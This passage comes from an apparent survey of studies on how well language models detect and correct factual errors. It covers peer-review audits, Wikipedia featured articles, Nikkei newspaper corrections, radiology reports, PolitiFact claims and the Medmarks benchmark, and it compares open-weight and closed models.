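The wording of the request matters for newer closed models too. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers. They gave three models either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of instructions on what to check. These are the shares of errors detected with the short request and then with the long instructions:

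| Model | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% → 61.3% | 63.9% → 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% → 53.3% | 43.9% → 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% → 37.3% | 11.1% → 51.1% |

With the short request, GPT-5.5 found more than five times as many errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Instructions reduced the gap considerably, so Gemini's low score came partly from not checking things it could have checked.

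In astrophysics, the hardest errors to detect were those in how a paper describes other work. With the long instructions, GPT-5.5 detected 18% of these in astrophysics and 58% in machine learning. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models know the machine learning literature better. Their own system, Skepthical, has to open the cited papers and compare them with the claim. It detected 47% in astrophysics and 53% in machine learning, so looking up the cited papers helped most in astrophysics. Claude Opus 4.7 could also fetch papers when it ran inside Claude Code, a program that lets it use tools, but it never did so in the astrophysics runs. It did write scripts to check calculations in those runs, and its detection of numerical errors rose from 79% to 91%.

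### Newer models and review systems

*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model on SPOT, using only the 29 equation and proof errors in its mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of these in a single pass. Google's tool, which runs on the same model, found 89.7%, or 26 of 29. The tool divides a paper into sections, spends more computation on the difficult ones and uses web searches to check the combined report for invented references. It also constructed a counterexample to a false mathematical claim that the model alone had accepted.

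Jayaram and colleagues compare these results with o3's 21.1%, but that figure covers all of SPOT, including the duplicated images that o3 never found. On equations and proofs alone, o3 had already found 62.6% of the errors within four runs. The new grader is also more lenient than the old one, accepting any logically equivalent description of an error. Models have clearly improved, but by less than the jump from 21% to 55% suggests. A newer model may also have seen the public withdrawal notices in training. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) points out that planted errors have an advantage here because a system can't find them by searching online.

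*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared closed and open-weight models on the same planted errors in 24 papers from eight fields. The errors ranged from changed signs in equations to false claims and faulty reasoning. Each model reviewed the papers first with a single prompt and then inside OpenAIReview, an open-source program that goes through a paper passage by passage while keeping a summary of its definitions, equations and claims.

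| Model | Single prompt | With OpenAIReview |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 59.8% | 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (closed) | 54.3% | 68.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (open-weight) | 31.0% | 55.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (closed) | 31.4% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B (open-weight) | 31.4% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (closed) | 14.7% | 33.0% |

The two large closed models were well ahead, but the smaller closed models did no better than the open-weight ones, so the leaders' advantage probably reflects their size and cost more than whether their weights are public. DeepSeek-V4-Flash inside OpenAIReview came close to GPT-5.5 with a single prompt. Zubeldia and colleagues also tested two small open-weight models trained for reviewing, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Each found less than 3% of the errors, so training on reviews evidently did not make up for their size.

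Different models miss different errors, so the six models in the table together found 83.3%, almost 12 percentage points more than GPT-5.5 alone. In Litvak's test of 100 planted errors, GPT-5.5 found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that no system found were all omissions, such as a missing statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. Since an omission is not a false statement, these seven are weak evidence of how well models find factual errors.

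Later models may do better. *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026), an article on the Russian science site N + 1, reports that language models outperformed people in a test on methodological errors in clinical studies, with Claude Opus 5.5 scoring 99%. Methodological errors need not involve a false statement either, so the score may not carry over to factual errors.

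### How many flags are worth reading

High recall is less useful if it comes with a long list of doubtful comments. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers to catch 71 errors, and Litvak did not check whether the other comments were right. Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview online for anyone to use. Users voted on only 690 of its 27,587 comments, 407 in favour and 283 against. A language model sorted the negative votes and attributed 109 to false alarms and 49 to trivial objections.

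Zubeldia and colleagues also ran their reviewers on unaltered copies of the papers. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags were clearly false. This is encouraging, but language models and automatic checks made these judgments, and the rate leaves out flags labelled ambiguous. Flags about mathematics were much less reliable. The checks rejected 30% of them in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, but one of Skepthical's own components did the checking, so some of the rejected flags may have been right.

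Two reports from late 2026 give very different impressions of how well current models check published papers. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes a mathematician's use of AI to check a few dozen papers. The AI flagged one mistake in each of five papers, and all five mistakes were real. One was in a proof that Castillo-Ramirez had co-written and had long doubted.

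The other report concerns a widely shared claim that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) describes how Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist, looked at a few of these claimed errors. The first was a paper's statement that its simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the wording was perhaps generous but supported by the evidence, and so not an error. Claude's proposed correction relied on a single calibration method that astrophysicists generally avoid.

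Neither report is a systematic test, and both involve only a few flags. The difference may come partly from the subject, since a proof either works or doesn't, while it is a matter of judgement how closely a simulation must match observations before a paper can claim that it does. Bianchi and colleagues had told their checker not to flag matters of judgement, which probably improved its precision.

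## Errors in encyclopedia articles, newspapers and radiology reports

Researchers who plant errors in a text have a complete list of them, but for accidental errors they have to build the list from what somebody happened to notice, which limits what a test can measure. Wikipedia editors can check the errors a model reports, which measures its precision but not how many errors it missed. Newspaper correction notices provide known errors for a model to look for, but they don't cover every error in print. Hospital records of changes to radiology reports show which errors somebody caught and fixed.

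### A month of featured articles

In *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles*, Tilman Bayer (2025) describes a test of GPT-5 on the featured articles that Wikipedia shows on its main page, one each day. Only about 0.1% of articles are featured, a status they get after other editors review them for accuracy, completeness and style. For 31 days in October and November 2025, Bayer gave GPT-5, set to extended thinking, a link to the day's article and asked it to find at least one error. GPT-5 could search the web and usually cited what it found. Bayer, who has made more than 50,000 edits since 2003, checked each report.

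GPT-5 reported an error in every article, and Bayer accepted at least one report in 28 of the 31 articles (90%). Of the 56 separate reports in the results table, Bayer accepted 38 (fixing 35 and leaving three that needed more work or a wider discussion), rejected 13, and could not settle four. The remaining report depended on a condition that didn't apply. About three quarters of the reports with a clear verdict were right.

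One accepted error was the claim that the Pelješac peninsula in Croatia had no roads until 1946. GPT-5 found a tourist board's account of a road from Napoleon's time. The article's own source said only that the peninsula had no roads for vehicles, and that the French had built some for pack animals. Other accepted errors could be spotted from the article alone. For example, the page on a New York skyscraper gave 67 floors in the introduction and 70 in the summary box, where an apparent vandal had changed the number five years earlier.

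GPT-5 wrongly disputed an article's statement that Tell es-Sakan, an ancient site in Gaza, lies less than a mile inland. It had used the wrong reference point, measuring two to three kilometres to the mouth of a nearby river valley. Bayer saw on a map that the article was probably correct.

At least four of the 13 rejected reports had little to do with facts, because GPT-5 had apparently misread the layout of the page. For example, it reported that a building's inflation-adjusted cost was missing, although the figure displayed normally in a browser. A lost square root sign caused a similar problem in the GPT-5 audit of AI papers.

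### How much weight 28 out of 31 can bear

Bayer was the only judge. Three of the accepted errors seemed nitpicky even to Bayer, and each was the only accepted error in its article, so a stricter judge might have counted errors in 25 articles (81%). One of the three was a statement that two British coins of the same diameter "could not co-exist", although both circulated for about ten years. Another editor replied that the sentence was fine and that Bayer's rewording had added a doubt the source doesn't express. If that editor is right, the correction made the article worse. Bayer wrote almost all the corrections without using GPT-5's wording, so the trial measures how well GPT-5 detects errors and provides very little evidence of how well it corrects them.

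The prompt is also worded as if every article contains an error. GPT-5 never replied that an article was correct, not even for the three in which Bayer accepted nothing. Since nearly all the articles did contain errors, the trial can't show how often GPT-5 would report errors in an article that has none, but the order of its reports gives a hint. Bayer accepted the first error that GPT-5 named in 24 of the 31 articles (77%), but only 14 of the 25 further errors (56%). The numbers are small, so the difference may be chance, but it is consistent with GPT-5 listing its strongest candidate first.

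Several editors objected to the headline's claim about Wikipedia's best articles in general. Articles on the main page are selected for variety and tend to have become featured more recently than other featured articles. Even if the 31 articles were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 75% to 97%.

Some of the rejected reports also stem from GPT-5's limited access to sources. It disputed the date of an event in an ancient war because the Greek historian Polybius doesn't give one, but the article had taken the date from a modern book that GPT-5 probably couldn't open. An editor who trusted such a report would have removed a supported statement.

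Nobody knows how many errors GPT-5 missed, but *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani et al., 2025) gives a rough idea of how many there might be. It describes CLAIRE, a system that uses a language model to search Wikipedia for statements that contradict a given fact. According to The Signpost (2025), a newspaper written by Wikipedia editors, CLAIRE flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen facts, and people confirmed 23 of them, or 3.3% of the sample. This is a minimum because CLAIRE can miss contradictions.

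When two facts contradict each other, often only one is wrong. Suppose, then, that half of the 3.3% are errors, and that errors are spread evenly. The chance that an article with n facts contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − 0.0165)^n

The chance of at least one error reaches 90% at about 140 facts, and many featured articles are longer than that. An article with 500 facts would have a 90% chance of containing an error even if fewer than one fact in 200 were wrong. Bayer's result is therefore quite believable, and less alarming than the headline suggests, because an encyclopedia can have an error in almost every long article while well over 99% of its statements are true.

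CLAIRE seems to work best as an aid to people. In a trial, experienced editors found 64.7% more contradictions in the same time when they used it. Without a person, the best system had an AUROC of 75.1%, which means it ranked a contradictory fact above a consistent one about 75% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

### What a newspaper had to correct

Correction notices have an advantage over Bayer's trial because the newspaper has established both the error and the truth without the model's help. Iwamoto and colleagues sorted the 234 Nikkei notices, from 2020 to 2023, into 121 wrong words, 79 wrong numbers, 30 errors that required rewriting a phrase, and four grammatical errors. The table lists the seven kinds of error they then planted in other articles. Its last column shows how well GPT-5.4 found planted errors of each kind in a parallel test on articles from Wikinews, a public news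 site, where its overall F1 was 45.0%.

| Kind of error | Notices | Example from a notice | GPT-5.4, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong name | 57 | Washington State for Oregon State | 43.7% |
| Wrong number, same length | 29 | Capital of 30 million yen for 35 million | 37.3% |
| Wrong date | 24 | June 2020 for June 2021 | 34.0% |
| Wrong character, right sound | 23 | A manager's surname, Honda, in the wrong characters | 40.8% |
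| Wrong number of digits | 15 | 2 tons for 20,000 tons | 70.2% |
| Opposite meaning | 14 | Youth employment rate for youth unemployment rate | 41.2% |
| Wrong unit or period | 11 | Per barrel for per gallon | 57.1% |

The planting methods imitate how such mistakes arise. To get a wrong character, a program turned a person's name into its phonetic spelling and converted it back to different characters, as a hurried typist might. To get a wrong name, a language model filled a blank with another name of the same type. The researchers left out near-synonyms, such as "sales" for "operating profit" (18 notices), because swapping them often didn't make the sentence false. The seven kinds cover 173 of the 234 notices, so the planted errors resemble the newspaper's real ones fairly well, at least by type.

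GPT-5.4 was best at finding wrong digits and units, which tend to produce absurd quantities. It was worst at finding wrong dates and wrong numbers of the right length, which look as plausible as the true values.

Two of the altered articles illustrate why GPT-5.4 did better when the text itself revealed the error. One says that a company's 306 stores in 2015 had "decreased" to 693 by 2019, which a model can catch by comparing the two numbers. The other describes a banker who had long served President Obama and was leaving Deutsche Bank. Nothing in that sentence is odd, so a model can catch the error only if it has learned that the client was Donald Trump and makes that connection while reading. Most of the planted errors required outside knowledge like this. A few were harder still, such as 31% in place of 24% in a comparison between Europe and the United States, which even a well-informed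 reader would probably miss.

### Real corrections were much harder

GPT-5.4 reached a word-level F1 of 52.0% on the planted errors in Nikkei articles. Iwamoto and colleagues then tested it on 147 real errors from the notices, excluding errors in charts and tables and errors that could not be fixed by replacing a word. Its F1 fell to 16.9%.

The most likely reason is that the errors in correction notices had already got past a writer and editors, who would have removed most of the errors that a careful reader can spot. *FLAWS* created a similar effect on purpose by keeping only the planted errors that a model had missed. Many of the errors in correction notices also concern obscure facts. A model is unlikely to have information on how a particular manager writes the name Honda, or whether a small firm has capital of 30 or 35 million yen.

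The way the artificial errors were inserted probably also made them easier to spot. In 75 of the altered articles, the replacement was ungrammatical or odd enough to be recognizable as an error, such as a financial period running "from April to April".

GPT-5.4's F1 of 16.9% doesn't show how many errors it missed. A model could get about that score by finding 10% of the wrong words and being right in 54% of its reports, or by finding 60% and being right in 10%. The first model would be little use to an editor, but a newspaper that prints few articles might accept the second model's false alarms. As on SPOT, a model could also lose points for marking a real error that nobody had listed.

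The study includes no large open model or small closed one, so it can't separate the effect of openness from that of size. On the planted errors, training the small Qwen model reduced the F1 gap between it and GPT-5.4, which had no such training, by about three fifths. This makes it hard to attribute the original gap to GPT-5.4 being a closed model.

The answer format also mattered. When the researchers asked for whole sentences instead of single words, the untrained Qwen model's recall rose from 6.2% to 48.5%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 46.1%. Its precision was only 9.0%, so most of the sentences it copied out contained no errors.

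### Radiology reports that staff had changed

A radiology report describes the scan in its findings section and states the conclusion in its impression section. The two sections overlap, so an error in one often contradicts the other. For *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected 4,480 reports that staff at a hospital in Wenzhou had modified. They removed disputed cases, misdiagnoses, and reports whose errors they could confirm only by rechecking the images. The remaining 1,363 reports contained 1,551 errors, all of which radiologists had made in routine work.

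Eight models from 2023 to early 2025 checked 1,263 of these reports. The open-weight DeepSeek-R1 found 89% of the errors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 85%, and GPT-4, the weakest, found 65%. The two best models and eight people then read the other 100 reports, mixed with 100 that had no errors. Finally, the models read 200 English reports from a public American collection, half of which had planted errors.

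| Reader | Main set (1,431 real errors) | Second set (120 real errors) | English set (148 planted errors) | False alarms, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 83% | 94% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85% | 80% | 93% | 4% |
| Junior radiologists | – | 80% | – | 1% |
| Senior radiologists | – | 78% | – | 0% |
| Doctors in other fields | – | 66% | – | 13% |
| People who are not doctors | – | 38% | – | 17% |

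DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as the radiologists, and its lead of three to five points could be due to chance. It took 17.1 hours to process the main set, while Claude took 2.8. In the second set, it found 53% of the wrongly added words, while the best radiologists found 89%. DeepSeek-R1 was especially good at finding errors of location (97%), such as a lesion described as on the left in one section and on the right in another.

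The test's design favors the models. The researchers used language models, including DeepSeek-R1, to suggest candidate errors for the answer key. A senior radiologist made the final decisions, but the key was still more likely to include errors that DeepSeek-R1 can detect than errors it can't. The researchers also refined the prompt on 100 reports from the main set. This may explain part of the drop from 89% to 83% in the second set, although with 120 errors the drop could also be due to chance.

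An experienced radiologist judged 95% of DeepSeek-R1's corrections and 91% of Claude's to be valid. If these rates hold for the second set, the end-to-end correction rates there are roughly

DeepSeek-R1: 0.83 × 0.95 = 0.79

Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 0.80 × 0.91 = 0.73

These are about twice the estimate for the audit of AI papers. Correcting a radiology report is often easier because the right word is already in it. If the findings describe a fracture of the left hand and the impression says the right hand, a model can copy the side from one section to the other. But only the scan can show for certain which section is wrong. The radiologist rejected some corrections over terminology or writing habits, so not all of the other 5% and 9% were factual mistakes.

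### The same task when errors are rare

Half of the reports in Zhou and colleagues' second set contain an error, which is far more than a hospital would normally see. Three other studies used ordinary reports, and the share of alarms that were correct ranged from 6% to 90%.

In Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, DeepSeek-R1 read 800 Chinese emergency reports that nobody had yet reviewed. It found 117 real errors, and 56.5% of its flags were correct. That precision is close to what we would expect from Zhou and colleagues' figures. If 46 reports in 1,000 had an error, a model that caught 83% of them and flagged 3% of the correct reports would make about 38 correct flags and 29 false ones, for a precision of 57%. The match is partly luck, since Shen and colleagues' reports evidently contained more errors than 46 per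 1,000.

The lowest precision comes from *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, which used 1,000 English reports from the same American collection. With a single prompt, the model sent 192 reports to a human reviewer, and only 6.3% of its alarms were correct. The researchers then added a step that first extracts the relevant parts of a report and another that checks each alarm before a person sees it. The number of reports to review fell to 88 and precision rose to 15.9%, while the model found no fewer errors. An earlier version, *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework* (2025), identifies the model as OpenAI's o3. With the smaller o4-mini, precision was 8.1%, so the checking step seems to need a capable model.

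*Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports by far the best result. The study used 95,582 reports from a hospital in Kunming, and two senior radiologists judged that 4.6% of them contained an error. The open-weight Qwen3 flagged 99% of the reports with errors, and 90% of the reports it flagged did contain one. The researchers had chosen Qwen3 over GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 in a trial on 10,000 of the reports.

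The rarity of errors explains only part of this range. Based on the published figures, o3 with a single prompt flagged about 18% of the reports in which it found no real error, and about 7.5% after the extra steps. Qwen3 flagged about 0.5% of the correct reports. Some of the difference may come from what the researchers counted as an error. In the Kunming study, the two radiologists labelled every report using a precise list of five error types, including misnumbered conclusions and stray words. Flagging a trivial slip would therefore count as correct there, but might count as a false alarm in another study.

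In the Kunming study, Qwen3's accuracy was 0.96 in the trial that selected it and 0.99 on the full set of reports. If errors were as common in the trial as in the full set, a program that never reported an error would have scored about 0.95 in the trial, almost as high as Qwen3. The trial used a sample of the same reports, so it is unclear why the model made mistakes several times as often there, unless the two figures measure different things.

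The prompt mattered here, as it had on MEDEC. Shen and colleagues also planted errors in emergency reports. Without examples in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1 found 51% of them, while GPT-4o and the open-weight Qwen3-235B each found 33%. On a smaller set, adding six example reports to the prompt raised DeepSeek-R1's rate from 61% to 84%. Zhou and colleagues' prompt also included examples, so someone who simply pastes in a report should expect a lower rate than their 89%.

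### Why the scores differ so much between settings

The 89% for radiology reports is recall and the 16.9% for the newspaper is an F1 score, so they are not directly comparable. But a large gap would probably remain if both studies reported recall, because GPT-5.4's recall was only 38.8% even on the planted newspaper errors.

Much of the difference probably depends on whether the text itself contains evidence of the error. Zhou and colleagues removed the errors that only the images could reveal, so a reader could catch almost all the rest from the text. The same is true of the errors in MEDEC's hospital notes. A newspaper article usually states a name or a sum only once, or repeats the mistake each time, so nothing else in the article contradicts it. If Zhou and colleagues had kept the misdiagnoses, the models' scores would have been much lower, since a model that reads only text can't detect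 a tumor that the radiologist overlooked.

The errors also came to light in different ways. The hospital's records contain errors that its own staff noticed and changed, while Nikkei's notices cover errors that its staff missed before printing. A model that reads about as well as a professional would probably do well on the first kind and badly on the second, even if it were equally skilled at both subjects. For an employer, the second kind is arguably the more useful test, because a model that finds only what colleagues would have found saves time but doesn't make the final text more accurate. Bayer's trial is encouraging in this respect. Featured articles have passed a review and are widely read, yet one of the accepted errors, which confused a city's sheriff with the county sheriff, had apparently survived for almost 16 years.

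In Bayer's trial, GPT-5 could also look things up, whereas Iwamoto and colleagues deliberately tested what models know without outside sources. A search could settle who the banker's client was or how a manager writes a name, but only if the model suspects an error or checks every statement. Retesting GPT-5.4 on the 147 real newspaper errors with a search tool would show how much of its low score was due to missing knowledge. The researchers would have to block the corrected articles and the correction notices from the search results.

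## Open-weight and closed models on the same tests

The open-weight DeepSeek-R1 found more of the real errors in Zhou and colleagues' radiology reports than any closed model, while the closed GPT-5.4 scored far higher than two open-weight models on the Nikkei articles. Scores are only comparable within one test, because the errors, prompts and scoring differ between tests. The table below gives the best open-weight score and the best closed score on each of 14 tests that included both kinds of model. The PolitiFact row comes from *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025), in which 15 models rated political claims. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the tests on which open-weight models did best relative to closed ones come first.

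| Test | Measure | Best closed model | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues' emergency reports | Planted errors found, no examples in the prompt | GPT-4o, 33 | DeepSeek-R1, 51 |
| Zhou and colleagues' radiology reports | Real errors found | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 85 | DeepSeek-R1, 89 |
| Mis-prompt | Factual errors corrected | Claude 3.5, 36 | Llama-3.3-70B, 40 |
| ReFACT | Accuracy on single answers | GPT-4o, 67 | Gemma-3-27B, 71 |
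| RPCBench | Flaws noticed | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 60.0 | Qwen3.5-122B, 59.8 |
| MedRECT, English | Errors located | GPT-5, 96.3 | gpt-oss-120b, 92.6 |
| FLAWS | Errors found in ten guesses | GPT-5, 39.1 | DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1, 35.2 |
| PolitiFact claims | F1 without evidence | o1, 38 | DeepSeek-R1, 31 |
| MEDEC | Detection accuracy, rewritten prompt | GPT-5, 78.5 | Qwen3-32B, 69.0 |
| SPOT, text only | Errors found | o3, 25.7 | Qwen3-235B, 15.4 |
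| Nikkei articles | F1 on planted errors | GPT-5.4, 52.0 | Qwen3-Swallow-8B, trained for the task, 36.2 |
| Nguyen and colleagues' papers | Planted errors found with OpenAIReview | GPT-5.5, 71.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 55.8 |
| MedErrBench, English | Localization accuracy | Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro, 77 | DeepSeek-R1 and V3, 58 |
| Correction suppression | Falsehoods corrected alone and never accepted in a task | Qwen3.5-Plus, 79.7 | Qwen3.5-9B, 52.3 |

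(Chen, Lin and colleagues do not count Qwen3.5-Plus among their open-weight models, so it is in the closed column.)

### Who leads, and by how much

An open-weight model has the top score on four of the 14 tests, but there are reasons to discount most of these leads. On Mis-prompt, the 4-point lead amounts to only about 13 prompts. That test also included nine open-weight models and four closed ones, and the best of nine somewhat noisy scores will tend to be higher than the best of four. In Zhou and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-R1 helped write the answer key. On the emergency reports, the leading open-weight model was a reasoning model and GPT-4o is not, while the open-weight Qwen3-235B only tied with GPT-4o. The ReFACT lead is more reliable because it is based on about 2,000 verdicts.

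Closed models lead on the other ten tests. On RPCBench, MedRECT, FLAWS and the PolitiFact claims, where large open-weight models were tested, the lead is between 0 and 7 points. On the remaining six, it is 9 points or more.

Three of those six tests left out the larger open-weight models. The open-weight models tested on the Nikkei articles had about 8 billion parameters, and those in Myles and colleagues' work on MEDEC had at most 32 billion. Nguyen and colleagues tested only the smaller of the two DeepSeek-V4 models, although the larger one came within a point of the best closed model on RPCBench. The Nikkei row also favors the open-weight side more than it appears to, because Iwamoto and colleagues had trained the Qwen model for the task.

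The last three tests included large open-weight models, and only one or two closed models led on each. On SPOT and MedErrBench, large open-weight models beat several closed ones. In the suppression study, Qwen3.5-Plus and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the only closed models that beat two small open-weight ones.

Scores often vary more within each group than between the best model in each group. With a single prompt, the closed models in Nguyen and colleagues' study found between 14.7% and 59.8% of the planted errors. On RPCBench, open-weight models ranged from 19.1% to 59.8%, with two Llama models from 2024 at the bottom. Someone choosing a model learns more from its name, size and age than from whether its weights are public.

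### A 45-point lead that came from web search

PolitiFact is an American fact-checking organization that rates claims on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire", its label for ridiculous falsehoods. One claim it rated false was that every McDonald's french fry comes from potatoes grown on farmland owned by Bill Gates. DeVerna and colleagues collected PolitiFact's fact-checks from 2007 to October 2024 and had 15 models rate the same claims. The models could also reply that they lacked the information. Ten were closed models from OpenAI and Google, and five were open-weight models from Meta and DeepSeek.

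The main comparison covers 6,137 claims. The score is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the six ratings, each weighted equally. The last column gives the scores when each prompt included six summaries of PolitiFact articles, without web search.

| Model | Own knowledge | With web search | With PolitiFact summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (closed, reasoning) | 0.38 | – | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (closed) | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
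| DeepSeek-R1 (open-weight, reasoning) | 0.31 | – | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (open-weight) | 0.25 | – | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o mini (closed) | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.2 90B (open-weight) | 0.20 | – | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 11B (open-weight) | 0.15 | – | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (open-weight) | 0.14 | – | 0.38 |

GPT-4o with web search beat the best open-weight model by 45 points, but without search it scored 5 points below that model. None of the open-weight models in this study had a search tool, but such models can use one, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' FactCorrector gave web search results to four of them. Anyone comparing the chatbots as sold would have credited the whole 45-point lead to the closed model.

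Having a search tool did not guarantee better results, either. Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly worse with Google's search switched on, and only 14 of its answers contained a web address. GPT-4o included one in 64% of its answers, and 46% linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim. Much of its gain may therefore come from finding the published verdict. There is no such article for a wrong date in a draft report, so search would probably help less there.

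Reasoning made much less difference, and it did not clearly favor either group. DeepSeek-R1 scored 6 points higher than DeepSeek-V3. Among the closed models, o1 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4o, and o3-mini scored 1 point higher than GPT-4o. The thinking version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 3 points lower than the ordinary version.

The summaries raised scores by an average of 233% across all models and settings. DeVerna and colleagues infer, on weak evidence, that these models are limited by their access to the right information rather than by how they reason about it.

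Every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and 98% of the time one of the six summaries was about the claim being checked. A model could score well by finding that summary and copying the verdict, which takes careful reading but very little weighing of evidence.

Even so, the smallest models often failed. Llama 3.2 scored 0.38 with 3 billion parameters, 0.64 with 11 billion and 0.84 with 90 billion, and the much larger DeepSeek models came within 2 points of o1. Size therefore affects how well a model uses evidence as well as how much it knows. Adding web search to the summaries lowered GPT-4o mini's score from 0.89 to 0.81 but raised GPT-4o's from 0.90 to 0.92, the best result in the study.

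The low scores in the first column partly reflect the fine rating scale, on which rating a "Pants on Fire" claim "False" counts as a mistake. DeVerna and colleagues mention an earlier study in which GPT-3 reached nearly 70% accuracy when the only choices were true and false. Even GPT-4o with search and summaries correctly rated only 64% of "Pants on Fire" claims, compared with at least 93% of claims in every other category. The DeVerna study tests only verdicts, so it provides no evidence about corrections.

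The choice of measure can reverse the order of two models. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the right verdict on 66.5% of claims and DeepSeek-R1 on 55.1%, but a panel of four judge models rated DeepSeek-R1's work higher overall, including its handling of evidence and its written justifications. One judge was DeepSeek-V3, but the panel rated DeepSeek-V3's own work much lower than Gemini's, so simple favoritism toward one developer doesn't explain the result. Readers who want a verdict could reasonably choose a different model from those who want a well-argued explanation.

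### Size and token use on medical tests

*Medmarks* covers far more models than any of the tests above, with 61 models in 71 configurations and 30 medical benchmarks. One of the benchmarks is MEDEC, represented by its 597 exam-based notes. The researchers rank models by win rate. They compare a model with every other model on each benchmark, counting a win as 1 and a tie as 0.5, and average the results. Larger benchmarks get more weight, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of items, N:

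win rate = Σ (log N × win rate on the benchmark) / Σ log N

MEDEC belongs to the open-ended group of benchmarks, where language models grade the answers, and by this formula it accounts for less than a tenth of that group's ranking. The rankings therefore describe medical ability in general, of which error correction is a small part. They are still useful for examining size and cost. These are the results on the benchmarks whose answers a program can check:

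| Class | Parameters | Average win rate | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | Under 7 billion | 0.373 | Qwen3 4B Thinking, 0.489 |
| Small | 7 to 19 billion | 0.455 | Qwen3 14B Thinking, 0.537 |
| Medium | 20 to 40 billion | 0.502 | Qwen3 30B-A3B Thinking, 0.560 |
| Large | Over 40 billion | 0.546 | GLM 4.7, 0.620 |
| Closed | – | 0.645 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 0.663 |

The first four classes are all open-weight, so an average of open-weight models would mostly reflect how many small models the researchers included. The best open-weight model, GLM 4.7, did about as well as GPT-5.2 (0.624). But size does not reliably predict how well an individual model does. Qwen3 4B Thinking had a slightly higher win rate than Hermes 4 70B, which has more than 17 times as many parameters.

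The tests do not include the largest open-weight models. The researchers ran open-weight models on a single machine with eight 80-gigabyte graphics processors, which hold 640 gigabytes in total. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, would not fit even at one byte per parameter. The gap between GLM 4.7 and the best closed model may therefore overstate the gap between open-weight and closed models.

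A few weeks' difference in when researchers choose their models can also roughly double or halve the apparent lead. In an earlier version, Sophont's *Medmarks v0.1, a new LLM benchmark suite of medical tasks*, the best open-weight model was Qwen3 235B, 0.034 behind GPT-5.1. The later version added a new open-weight leader, GLM 4.7, and a new closed leader, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and the gap was 0.043. It would have been about 0.020 if the researchers had added only GLM 4.7, and about 0.060 if they had added only Gemini.

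On the open-ended benchmarks, which include MEDEC, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 came first with win rates of 0.639 and 0.624. The open-weight models Baichuan M3 (0.568), gpt-oss-120b at high effort (0.551) and Qwen3 235B (0.516) followed, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.500) and Gemini 3 Pro Preview (0.471). OpenAI's GPT-5 mini was one of the two judges on most of these benchmarks, which may have helped OpenAI's models, including gpt-oss-120b.

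Open-weight models often generated much more text to get these results. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged fewer than 500 tokens per answer, while GLM 4.7 used about 2,700. In the earlier version, Sophont found that Qwen3 235B needed five to six times as many tokens as Claude Sonnet 4.5 to match it. However, the closed models Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4 also wrote at length and cost about ten times as much per question as the other closed models, and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b at medium effort was nearly as brief as GPT-5.1.

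Generating the extra text costs money even when the weights are free. At $2 per processor-hour, running GLM 4.7 on the checkable benchmarks cost $937, while gpt-oss-120b at medium effort cost $11 and had a win rate only 0.043 lower. These costs are rough because the researchers had not tuned every model for speed. The ranking might have been different at equal effort, since the models ran at their default settings, with no thinking for Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium effort for the two GPT models and high effort for Gemini.

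### Training and compressing an open-weight model

Anyone can train an open-weight model further, an advantage that rankings of models as released leave out. *Medmarks* compares several medical models with the general models they were trained from, a comparison that MedRECT lacked. Medical training raised the win rate of Gemma 3 27B from 0.461 to 0.502 and that of Ling Flash 2.0 from 0.517 to 0.552. Baichuan M3, which was trained from Qwen3 235B, did better than that model on the open-ended benchmarks but slightly worse on the checkable ones (0.598 against 0.603).

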